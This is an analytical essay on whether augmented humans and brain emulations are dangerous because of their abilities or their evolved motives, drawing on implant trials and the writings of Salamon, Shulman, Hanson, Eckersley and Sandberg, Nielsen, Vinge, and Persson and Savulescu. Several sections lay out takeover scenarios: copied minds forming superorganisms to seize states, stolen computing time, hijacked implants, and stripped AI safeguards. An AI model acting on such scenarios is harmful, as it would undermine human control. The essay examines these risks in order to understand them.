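# Are Augmented Humans Dangerous Because of Their Technology or Because of Their Human Motives?

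## The question and the beings it concerns

Human augmentation is any technical change that raises what a person can do beyond the ordinary human range. A pill that let a student remember every page she had ever read would qualify, but glasses do not, because they only bring a short-sighted person's vision up to the ordinary level. An augmented being is a person whom such a change has altered, or a mind that derives from a person, such as a working copy of a brain in software. Many writers expect that augmented beings could be dangerous to everyone else, but they disagree about whether the danger would come from the new abilities or from the human ambitions and grudges these beings would still have.

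Suppose a tax lawyer's thinking runs a thousand times faster than it did last year, but her character hasn't changed. While her colleagues sleep for eight hours, she has the equivalent of eleven months to think. She has always been a little vain and has always wanted to run the firm. Last year this made her tiresome at partners' meetings, but now she might gain power well beyond the firm. The danger seems to depend on her ambition as well as her speed, even though only her speed has changed. A colleague who wanted only to finish early and get back to her garden would probably use the same speed to plan the garden.

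The answer also bears on artificial intelligence. A takeover is the seizure of lasting control over society, without consent, by a machine, a person or a small group. The machine people usually fear is an artificial mind built from scratch, not derived from any human brain. If power is dangerous because humans evolved an appetite for it, such a machine may lack the motive that makes power dangerous. If ability alone is enough to make a being dangerous, the machine's origin does not matter. And if human decency normally keeps people from misusing their abilities, a machine without a human past is the most dangerous kind.

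### Four routes to an augmented being

Most people picture human augmentation as an implant. A brain–computer interface picks up electrical activity through electrodes in or near the brain, and software translates that activity into words or commands. This adds a channel from brain to machine but leaves the person's reasoning, memory and motives unchanged. The channel mostly runs one way. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes current speech implants as reading signals without sending stimulation back to the user. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other disorders, does send current into the brain, and a device that writes to the brain could in principle affect mood and drive as well as movement. A living person with machine parts joined to the body or nervous system is a cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism".

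Drugs and genetic changes act on the brain's own tissue. Existing stimulants can keep a tired person awake and attentive, but that falls far short of the lawyer. Genetic changes might one day do more, though intelligence depends on many genes with small effects. Both methods leave the being with one body, one brain and a need for sleep. It is harder to say which parts of a person's character they leave unchanged, because the brain chemistry that affects alertness also affects appetite and mood. If the change is made to an embryo, there is no earlier self whose character could survive it.

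Brain emulation would add the most capability. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would, and nobody has yet made one of a human brain. It would change a mind's substrate, the physical material it runs on, from neurons to computer chips. The mind could then think faster on faster chips, and it could be copied and backed up. A faithful emulation would, by definition, leave the person's character unchanged, so a thousand copies of the tax lawyer would all want to run the firm.

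Working closely with external software involves no surgery or other direct change to the brain. A person who directs a capable AI system gains knowledge and labour she could not supply herself, but only while she is connected to it. She still chooses the tasks according to her own motives, at least until long habit begins to change what she wants.

All four can serve intelligence amplification, which means making humans more intelligent, as opposed to building an intelligent machine.

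### What implants can do in late 2026

No implant yet raises a healthy person's intelligence. The devices now in trials partly restore abilities that patients lost to illness or injury, sometimes with impressive results.

The fullest record comes from a man in his forties who was paralysed and barely able to speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the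 decoder got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversation, which was a harder test, he rated 53% of sentences correct without repair, repaired another 13%, and judged 26% mostly correct. Healthy speakers manage around 150 words a minute, so the same device would be slower than their own speech.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, works mainly on helping people control computers. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's publications, an able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits (yes-or-no choices) a second, and several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range. On 25 November 2026 the company said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the large study required before it can apply to sell the device. The device remains investigational and does not restore movement, sensation or natural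 speech, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company as saying the trial will look for "functional outcomes that improve independence in daily life", and higher intelligence is not among the trial's stated aims.

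China's regulator approved a brain implant for sale early in 2026. Its official name includes "Hand Motor Augmentation", which overstates what it does. People with spinal cord injuries who cannot close their fingers use it to work an air-driven glove. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reports that patients could grasp somewhat better after all 36 procedures. In July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a paralysed patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved implant.

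Synchron, a New York firm that threads its device into the brain through a vein, halted trials of its second version after a fault in the cable that carries the signals, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). The company says it found no safety problem. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds the general evidence on safety fragmented, with small groups of patients who sometimes appear in more than one study. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person would gain very little by accepting it.

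Some implant makers want to do more than restore lost abilities. Paradromics, a Texas company whose first participant began speaking her own words through its implant in 2026, describes its purpose as to "restore and enhance human capabilities". But the company also discusses research by Zheng and Meister that casts doubt on enhancement. In Paradromics' summary, human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits of information a second, however much the senses take in. That is close to what a person achieves with a mouse. If the estimate is right, the bottleneck lies inside the brain, and a faster connection out of a healthy brain would transmit little extra information.

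A more promising sign of augmentation came from the software used with an implant. Tesla Mag reports that one Neuralink participant, who cannot speak, can now think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. He needs the implant to do this, but anyone who can speak could give the same agent the same command aloud.

### Hardware and values

In this report, *hardware* means whatever augmentation adds to a being's abilities, such as speed, memory, copying or network links. It includes biological means, because a drug that doubled a person's memory would raise the same worries as a chip that did so. *Values* are the goals, drives and dispositions that determine what a being uses its abilities for, including bad ones such as a taste for cruelty. *Retained values* are those that an augmented being still has because it was, or was copied from, a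 human. *Alignment* is the match between what a powerful agent pursues and what the people affected by it want or value. Retained values may help or hurt alignment.

Hardware and values are hard to separate in humans because the brain carries both. The owner of a computer can replace the processor and keep her files, but nobody can do the same with a brain. Doctors give certain dopamine drugs to people with Parkinson's disease to help them move, but the drugs can also affect patients' values, and some patients start to gamble compulsively. Changes to memory can affect values too, since someone who forgets nothing may find it harder to forgive.

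Even an increase in speed alone may change a person's character. When a colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question, the tax lawyer experiences a wait of nearly three hours, and her regard for her colleagues probably wouldn't last the month. That would be value drift, a gradual change in a being's values that it did not choose or would earlier have rejected. The lawyer with new speed and an unchanged character is therefore an idealisation, though a useful one. It is most reliable for a device that only reads signals out, and least reliable for drugs that act on the whole brain.

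### Whether tool users are cyborgs already

One objection is that the question does not arise, because humans have always been part machine. The philosopher Andy Clark argued this in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), and Levy (2004), in *Cyborgs-R-Us*, applies the claim to people's fear of cyborgs. On this account, the brain alone is not all that impressive, and people became clever by thinking with things outside their skulls, such as fingers for counting, writing for memory, and Arabic numerals for long division.

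Clark's best evidence comes from chimpanzees. An untrained chimpanzee can tell whether two objects are the same or different. Only chimpanzees that have learned to link sameness and difference with physical tokens can group pairs of objects by whether the objects in each pair match. The tokens make this easier because the chimpanzees can compare two tokens instead of two relations. Clark suggests that words do the same for humans. If so, a tool can supply an ability that was never latent in the brain, and the mind is not confined to the skull. Kevin Warwick, an engineer who put implants in his own body, called himself the world's first cyborg; Levy replies that the first cyborgs appeared about 100,000 years earlier.

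Levy distinguishes this broad sense of "cyborg" from the narrow one, which requires chips and sensors in the body. He doubts that such implants are worth the trouble when binoculars, for example, can provide infrared vision. He concludes that the dangers and benefits of cyborgs are "of a familiar kind", by which he means inequality, loss of privacy, surveillance and the tendency of networked people to hear only from those who agree with them.

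If Levy is right, augmented beings are just people with better tools, and the evidence to consult is the long record of how people have used tools. That would shift attention from the implant to its owner's motives and the rules that bind her.

The argument works well against the fear it was meant to answer, that machine parts would destroy human nature, but much less well against the fear of harm to others. A spear and a nuclear missile are both tools in the broad sense, yet the missile is far more dangerous. Levy's remark about binoculars also covers only some of the routes to augmentation. A person can carry a memory aid in a pocket, but no pocket device could make her think a thousand times faster or give her nine hundred copies of herself.

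AI agents also weaken Levy's case that little will change, though they strengthen his case that implants are unnecessary. He expected that access to facts would not transform human thinking, and he criticised Clark for treating instant access to a dictionary as if it were knowledge of what words mean, which is a skill. But an AI agent that completes a task unaided does more than look things up.

The anthropologists Thomas and Veldhuis, in *Your Body as Part Machine*, reserve "cyborg" for people whose built-in parts give them abilities beyond those of others. The man with ALS does not meet that standard. In the narrow sense of the word, he is a cyborg but not yet an augmented being, because his implant brings him towards the ordinary range of ability and not past it. Clark's point still applies as a caution about that range, which already includes what people can do with writing and telephones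 and will move again.

### Why the harm does not divide into two shares

The danger cannot be divided into a share from the hardware and a share from the values, because their effects multiply. If *p* is the chance that a being turns its abilities to hostile use, and *H* is the harm it could then do, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. As an invented example, suppose the chance of hostile use is 0.001 for a being with benign values and 0.1 for one with hostile values, and the possible harm is 10 units with ordinary abilities and 10,000 with augmented ones.

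| | Ordinary abilities (*H* = 10) | Augmented abilities (*H* = 10,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign values (*p* = 0.001) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Hostile values (*p* = 0.1) | 1 | 1,000 |

Augmentation adds 9.99 to the expected harm when the being's values are benign (10 − 0.01) and 999 when they are hostile (1,000 − 1), so it does not contribute a fixed amount. Neither does hostility, which adds 0.99 in a being with ordinary abilities and 990 in an augmented one.

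The separate effects of hardware and hostility also do not add up to their combined effect. Expected harm rises by 999.99 from the safest corner of the table to the most dangerous. Hardware alone accounts for 9.99 of that and hostility alone for 0.99. The remaining 989.01 appears only when both are present, so crediting it to either cause would be arbitrary.

The two causes can be separated as ratios. The hardware multiplies expected harm by 1,000 in both rows of the table, and hostility multiplies it by 100 in both columns, so we can compare which factor varies more. But both multipliers come from invented inputs, so the comparison is only as good as the evidence that can replace them. It also assumes that *p* stays the same when *H* rises. If great power makes its owner more willing to do harm, augmentation raises *p* as well as *H*.

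In the table, the benign augmented being has an expected harm of 10, ten times that of the hostile ordinary one, which is a problem for the view that good character settles the matter. Different numbers could reverse the order. The disagreement is therefore about how much *p* and *H* differ among the beings that people might create, whether the two rise and fall together, and who could keep either one low.

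There are four main views on where the danger lies. The first is that it lies in the technology, because abilities this powerful make any lapse or mistake dangerous. The second is that it comes from the drives for status and dominance that humans inherited through evolution, which was the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's objection to intelligence amplification. The third is that human values are the safeguard, and an augmented being would be dangerous if it lost the sympathy and shame that restrain ordinary people. The fourth is that the danger comes from unequal power and weak institutions, which would let a few augmented people do as they liked with everyone else.

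## The view that the technology is the danger

People who think the technology is the danger believe that some abilities are so powerful that ordinary motives would be enough to cause a catastrophe, or that one could happen by accident. Their best example is brain emulation, because a mind in software gains abilities that no drug or implant could provide.

### What a mind gains by becoming software

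Anna Salamon described four of these abilities in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. It presented joint work with Carl Shulman for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. She first made the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual work a human can, and then extended it to emulations.

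The first digital mind would be very hard to make, but the next would take only as long as copying a program. If computer chips had accumulated for years before the software was ready, the population of digital minds could jump from one to billions. A digital mind that runs at human speed on one computer could also run faster on a better one, whereas a living person can't replace her neurons with faster ones.

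Copies of a single mind should also cooperate more easily than strangers, since they start with the same memories and character. A digital mind could also improve itself. If human researchers can design an AGI, an AGI with the same research skills could design a better one. Salamon admitted that a brain is a poor candidate for this, because it "looks a whole lot like spaghetti code". But emulations could try small variations in biology or education, as evolution did, and copy whichever version worked. They could also do AI research faster than living researchers and eventually build an AGI.

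None of this depends on what the mind wants. Salamon's reason for fearing the result is just as general. Any intelligent being with goals will see ways to rearrange the world to suit them, and a more intelligent being can rearrange more of it. She thinks that most ways of changing the world on a very large scale would kill us. (She still thought that humanity's chances were probably better with emulations than without, partly because they would start out with human values.)

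### A four-year lead

Salamon gave an example of what speed could do in an arms race. The United States, she said, was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead were the first to emulate a brain, and had enough chips to run the emulation at a thousand times human speed, the emulation would have 4,000 years to think before the rival caught up. At a hundred times human speed, it would have 400 years. A hundred copies running at the higher speed would do a total of 400,000 years of labour in the same four years.

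Salamon meant this as good news, because the leader could spend centuries working out how to make an AI safe and still finish first. But the leader would have just as much time to work on weapons.

Thinking time does not turn into progress at a fixed rate, though. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) starts from the impression that thinking speed isn't what usually limits good ideas, but goes on to say that this undersells emulation. Experiments on cells or metals would take as long as ever, and to someone thinking a thousand times faster, a computer program that takes an hour would seem to take six weeks. An emulated mathematician would therefore gain far more from the lead than an emulated chemist.

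The thousandfold speed is also a long way off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed, so a four-year lead would be worth 20 years at human speed. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or roughly $175 million to $700 million a year if run continuously. By the post's estimate, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such chips by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. These figures are rough, and the detailed calculations are in appendices that the author says an AI system mostly wrote. Still, they suggest that running billions of copies would require much better chips than today's. The software isn't close either. According to the post, the most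 advanced simulation of a whole organism is of a tiny worm, and it cannot learn.

### Copies that die for one another

Copies of one person do not automatically want the same thing. A thousand copies of the tax lawyer would each want to run the firm *herself*, so copying her might only produce a thousand rivals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour copies that avoid this rivalry. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, as worker bees die for a hive.

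The advantage comes from deleting copies as freely as one makes them. Suppose an employer saves an emulation when it is most alert. For each short task, she starts a copy from that saved state, deletes it when the task is done and gives its computer to the next copy. Every task then gets a worker at its best, and nobody sleeps or gets bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best pupil as the model for the next generation and delete the rest. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted.

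The same method could keep them loyal. The group could test copies in staged situations and inspect their software to learn what they cared about. It could then delete each copy after a limited time, before experience made its values drift.

Shulman didn't think this required one peculiar set of values. A soldier who would die once for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Someone who thinks she survives as long as a similar enough mind does might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting last night's party. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But he conceded that the survey asked about a person's successor, and people may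 care less about a copy that split off from them last week.

Competition would lead employers to make copies until wages fell to the cost of renting a computer. Even a modest advantage would then let one family of copies outbid the others for computing time, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A government could forbid this, but Shulman, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, thought an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could quickly overtake one that banned them.

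He also considered how they would affect war, since deterrence works much less well on beings who do not mind dying. In one scenario, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Inhabitants who care about their own survival have an excellent reason not to strike. A superorganism would lose nine copies in ten and make more on the hardware it captured. Regaining its old numbers would take a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if it doubled every three weeks.

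A superorganism that won could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one trusted mind, and even assign a watcher to every resident. Shulman pointed out that such a government might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He also thought that rival superorganisms could use joint inspection teams, regularly reset to saved states, to enforce treaties that human governments can't. If he is right, copying could put everyone's future in the hands of whoever chose which mind to copy, but it would not necessarily lead to disaster.

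Shulman's Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) applied the same argument to any intelligent software that could replace human labour. This supports the view that the technology is the danger, because a machine built from scratch would face the same pressures as a copied human.

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, was not persuaded. He pointed out that shared values are common on small scales but rare on large ones. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. Keeping copies alike would be expensive, and copies that disappeared after each task could not adapt to different jobs. Minds bred for loyalty might also lose some mental agility. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains anyway. An emulation could agree to the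 terms of its life, including when it would end, before anyone created it.

Hanson is probably right about most of the economy, where workers who cannot learn from experience would be a serious handicap. His objection is weaker against Shulman's police state, because a guard who is reset every evening does not need to learn much, and his employer may prefer that he doesn't.

### Stolen computing time

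Hanson's alternative depends on enforceable property rights, which he said emulations would need to avoid being robbed or enslaved by others. A mind in software needs computing time to live, as people need food and housing, and it also needs computing time to make copies of itself. An emulation that could steal enough of it could multiply without earning anything and use the new copies to steal more.

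The danger of the technology itself is central to *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014), which examines whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic and what policy could do about them. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their rights to processor time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, which has nothing to do with the character of the person whose brain is scanned.

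Eckersley, who worked on computer security, later described why defenders may not be doing all they can. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records his view that engineers could build computers that stay encrypted at every level, but nobody does because they are less convenient to work with. Companies often encrypt data in transit and then decrypt it for processing. An emulation would be vulnerable on a machine that worked this way, because its mind would be decrypted the whole time it ran.

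Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Every second of an emulation's thought requires computation, so if chips are scarce when the first one works, it will be slow and have few copies. The number of emulations can then grow only as fast as factories make chips. If the software comes late, the chips will already be there. Assuming for simplicity that computing capacity doubles every year, a 20-year delay would raise the number of emulations the world might hold from 2,000 in 2026 to about two billion. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, lists the likely dangers of such a surplus as less time to respond and a better chance for small projects that may be careless about safety. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) likewise treats limited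 computing power as a natural barrier and recommends doing the research soon. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Bostrom expected emulation to bring a slower transition than other routes because it needs so much scanning equipment.

Salamon's safety researchers could have their 4,000 years of thought only if fast chips were plentiful, which is the situation that worried Eckersley and Sandberg. An early emulation would give the rest of the world time to adjust but would give the leader few extra years of thought.

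Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Presumably many scans would be waiting when the software finally worked, so no one person's copies would occupy all the world's computers. But the forum post on emulation estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes and at least a thousand laboratory workers. Few people would then have a scan in storage, and the first thousand emulations might all be copies of the same two or three people.

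Whether researchers should publish what they know also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that open research makes emulation safer if owners can keep their computers secure. Many groups could then run emulations, and none would have a long lead. If computers are hopelessly insecure, open software might mainly help thieves. They leaned towards the view that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommended open science and free software.

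*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns of a risk beyond software security, which is that other people could use what they learn from partial brain emulations to build a dangerous AI. Openness could then do harm even if nobody ever stole a computer and the researchers who published their work meant no harm.

### Implants that someone else controls

An augmented person's good character is a poor guarantee of safety if other people can take over her hardware. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, argues that brain–computer interfaces are making the nervous system part of a network and something rival powers may fight over. Regulators did not design existing rules on cybersecurity, medical safety and data protection to deal with deliberate attacks on neural signals. This gap in regulation does not show how likely an attack is.

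How much an attacker could do depends on the kind of implant. A device that only reads signals, like the speech implant of the man with ALS, gives an attacker no direct way to change what its owner wants. But the attacker might learn private words or send false ones in the owner's name, which would matter more if the owner used the implant to give orders to an AI agent. An attacker who controlled a device that sends current into the brain might alter its owner's mood until she did harm she would never have chosen. Inspecting her values beforehand would not have revealed this risk.

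An emulation would face this problem in full. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) mentions that some people who work on preserving brains for future revival fear that a person's mind might run on a system whose controller does not have that person's interests at heart. Salamon noted that "Big Brother" could keep restarting a person from a saved copy to hold her goals in place. She would still have her own memories and habits, but someone else would choose which of her moods other people encountered.

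Nobody can hijack a brain emulation yet, but many people with Parkinson's disease already have deep brain stimulators, which send current into the brain. These stimulators are far more common than implants that only read signals, and the risk of hijacking would grow if more of them accepted commands over a network.

### Nielsen on power

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) applies the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform humans at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, does not deny that such a system might escape human control, but he thinks the debate pays too much attention to this question. He thinks the main danger is the power the system would confer, whether humans or machines used that power.

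Nielsen's reason is that the same knowledge can help and harm. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern materials and molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. A system that understood the world far better than we do would discover dangerous facts along with useful ones. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove the safeguards or build a system without them. He thinks people will always be tempted to do this, because understanding the world is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share.

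The worst discovery would be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some such recipe exists. If it does, good intentions in most of the population would not help much. Suppose each person who could use the recipe has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Among a thousand such people, the chance that at least one uses it is about 0.1%. Among a million it is 63%, and among ten million it is more than 99.99%.

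Copies of one person would not behave so independently. A million copies of a carefully chosen woman might be almost as safe as she is, but if the people who chose her had misjudged her, they would have misjudged every copy too.

Nielsen extends his argument to human augmentation. Some people hope that implants or genetic engineering will let humans keep up with machines, but he thinks this misses the point, because smarter humans would also come closer to finding a recipe for ruin. He writes, "The issue isn't which substrate intelligence runs on". He also fears that makers or regulators of brain–computer interfaces could use them to reshape people's thoughts.

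He criticizes alignment research for a similar reason. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants is easier to sell, so alignment work may speed up the arrival of dangerous abilities without making the world better able to survive them.

The most frightening part of the argument is also the weakest, because nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, as Nielsen admits. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thought that one almost certainly doesn't exist, and neither could prove the other wrong. If the acquaintance is right, there is a limit to the damage one clever person can do, and ordinary defences might keep up with it.

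### Ability without ill will

An obvious objection to this view is that ability does nothing by itself. The colleague who used her thousandfold speed to plan her garden would threaten nobody, and most people do not want to destroy the world. Nielsen answers that a lot of people do want power over others, so competition for it could push dangerous abilities to their limit. That may be true, but if the argument depends on an instinct for domination, then the danger comes from human motives as well as the technology.

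A better answer is that people can cause harm by accident. Nielsen mentions scientists who engineered a mousepox virus and accidentally made it so deadly that it killed every mouse it infected, including vaccinated ones. Augmented scientists might be more careful, but they would also do more experiments. If they worked a thousand times faster and made a hundred times fewer mistakes per experiment, they would still have ten times as many accidents a year, and some of those accidents would involve much more powerful technology.

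The theft of hardware supports this view only in part, because a thief has a motive. But it shows that an augmented being's own values may not be the ones that matter. Even if society checked the character of every emulation and every person with an implant, someone with worse values could still take over their hardware and do harm.

Competition also needs a motive, but a very ordinary one. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating what people value. Shulman's emulations could bring about such a future by trying to stay in business. If a software alteration makes workers slightly more productive but carries some risk of insanity or changed values, a firm that refuses it will lose customers to one that doesn't, and will eventually be unable to afford computers. Every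 firm might regret the alteration and adopt it anyway. Salamon worried that, through the same process, employers would learn to separate job skills from the rest of a human personality and keep only the skills.

The objection is correct that some motive is always necessary, but curiosity or a wish to earn a living may be enough. This is why *p*, the chance of harm in the calculation *p* × *H*, never falls to zero even for a benign being, and why a very large *H* is worrying even when *p* is small. But *p* can still differ greatly from one being to another. Firms caught in the competition Shulman described could escape it if they all agreed to stop, and he thought it plausible that emulations would try. Agreement would be easier if none of them badly wanted to win.

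## The view that inherited human motives are the danger

Evolution may have left humans wanting to win far more than is good for them. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, raised this worry about intelligence amplification, an approach he liked. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he thought people would probably reach it more easily through amplification than through AI, because a human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He had also hoped amplification would be safer, since people would take part in the change themselves.

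One of Vinge's informal reviewers was less hopeful, objecting that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge reported this objection in the version he presented at a NASA symposium. The reviewer's complaint was about inequality, but Vinge added a reason to expect the elite to behave badly. Humans, he wrote, carry millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes them treat competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". The version that *Whole Earth Review* printed later that year omitted the reviewer's objection and the "fang and talon" comparison but kept the point about evolutionary baggage.

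Vinge thought competition need not be deadly. In today's world, he pointed out, losers copy the winners' tricks and join the winners' enterprises. When a firm loses a price war, a rival may buy it, and many of its staff will keep their jobs. An ancestor who lost a fight over food might have starved. Someone who still feels every contest as if survival depended on it may do terrible things to avoid a fairly comfortable defeat.

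Vinge (2005) returned to the point in a conference talk, paraphrasing his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis fears that our "bloody baggage" may be "unnecessary and suicidal" in present circumstances, and thinks that machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If people are going to turn themselves into gods anyway, Gannis says, there is only one person he would trust to go first, and he pats himself on the chest. Vinge called this a valid objection, apart from the last part, and said that any analysis of intelligence amplification should consider the danger. He still found amplification attractive and proposed some remedies, such as encouraging public research. Gannis was joking about going first, but most people would nominate themselves, and people who trust only themselves with great power have a good reason to race for it.

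### The argument in steps

Vinge gave the argument in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has seven steps:

1. Evolution gave humans motives that lead them to harm rivals and outsiders. (Empirical.)
2. People who gain new abilities keep these motives. (Empirical, and the answer may differ between an implant, a drug and a brain emulation.)
3. The same motive does more harm in a being with greater abilities. (Empirical, because it depends on how well other people can defend themselves.)
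4. Augmented humans would therefore be more dangerous than ordinary ones. (Follows from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. A machine built from scratch would lack these motives. (Empirical. That it *could* lack them is much easier to accept.)
6. Nothing else would make such a machine equally dangerous. (Empirical.)
7. Such a machine would therefore be safer than an augmented human. (Follows from 4, 5 and 6.)

Someone can fear augmented humans without trusting machines, since that fear depends only on the first four steps. Vinge claimed only that a machine "might possibly" be more benign. This is easier to defend than the claim that only inherited human motives would make a machine dangerous, which he never made. Anyone who believes in instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek survival, resources and power, will reject that stronger claim.

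This view and the view that technology is the danger both treat the new abilities as part of the threat, but they disagree about how much a change of motive would help. If Vinge is right, augmented beings without inherited human motives would be fairly safe, however capable they became. Nielsen would disagree, because they might still discover a recipe for ruin.

### The motives in question

The motives that matter most here are rivalry for status, loyalty to one's own group, revenge, cruelty, and care that fades with distance.

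Everyone can have enough food and warmth, but one person can gain status only if somebody else loses it. The tax lawyer can't run the firm while another partner is running it. If everyone at the firm became a thousand times faster, there would still be only one managing partner. So augmentation could make everybody rich without making them less competitive.

Group loyalty has a violent history. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) cite a claim that one in three young men in pre-industrial societies dies fighting other men, and a finding that two in five Yanomamo men of the Amazon have taken part in a murder. Anthropologists dispute how typical such figures are. Persson and Savulescu also quote the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks hostility to outsiders strengthened solidarity within groups until morality emerged. If he is right, our kindness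 to friends and our suspicion of strangers have a common origin, and it may be hard to keep one without the other.

Persson and Savulescu accept that anger may be necessary to make offenders change their ways, provided that it is in proportion to the offence. Proportion is harder to judge when one side has become far more powerful. The lawyer might once have taken revenge for an insult by not inviting a colleague to lunch, but with her new abilities she could ruin him in an afternoon.

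Cruelty is probably rarer than the other motives, but cruel people are harder to bargain with. A rival may settle for half the market, whereas a cruel person wants someone else to suffer and won't accept money instead.

People tend to care less about those who are far away, even when they bear them no ill will. According to Persson and Savulescu, most people in rich countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies. Hardly anyone gives that much, though most people would pull a drowning child out of a pond. Humans spent most of their history in small groups where everybody knew one another and nobody could affect people far away. An augmented being with the same feelings might do great harm to distant people simply because she didn't think about them much.

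### Improving intelligence before character

Persson and Savulescu first argued in 2008 that it is dangerous to make people more intelligent without also making them morally better. They said that great harm is much easier to cause than an equally great benefit. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups kill millions of people, and making people more intelligent would speed up that progress. In a large population, a few people will always want to use such power. Nobody yet knows how to improve human character enough to prevent this, so until somebody does, making people more intelligent is in one respect a change for the worse. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their view that "a single satanic character" might soon be able to end all life on Earth.

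Their remedy was moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In the calculation *p* × *H*, more intelligence raises *H*, the harm that people could do, and moral enhancement would lower *p*, the chance that they do it. The person who does the harm need not be augmented, since an ordinary fanatic could use a weapon that kind, augmented scientists discovered.

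Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputed nearly every step of the argument. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and that hardly anyone can save 32 people so quickly. Harris replied with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. Schuringa may have saved nine times as many people as the gunman killed, in about the same time.

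Persson and Savulescu answered that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else was trying to kill them. Most drivers could drive into a crowd on any day but will never have the chance to save as many people. They compared a person's life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card. Defence against weapons has the same imbalance, because defenders must stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

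The two sides also argued about smallpox. Harris thought that vaccination had probably saved at least as many people as the disease would have killed. Persson and Savulescu said it took ten years of work in every country to save, on a generous estimate, 300 million lives, while terrorists who released a modified virus at every major airport could kill as many people much sooner.

Persson and Savulescu are probably right that causing harm is easier than preventing it, but this doesn't show that greater intelligence would favour the people who cause it. They themselves observe that colonists spread smallpox with infected blankets, while protecting people took a vaccine and sophisticated medical research. If defence is the harder intellectual problem, more intelligence might help the defenders more. This argument is weaker for a newly engineered virus, because making one also takes expertise.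 Harris hoped that scientists with improved minds would develop a vaccine in time.

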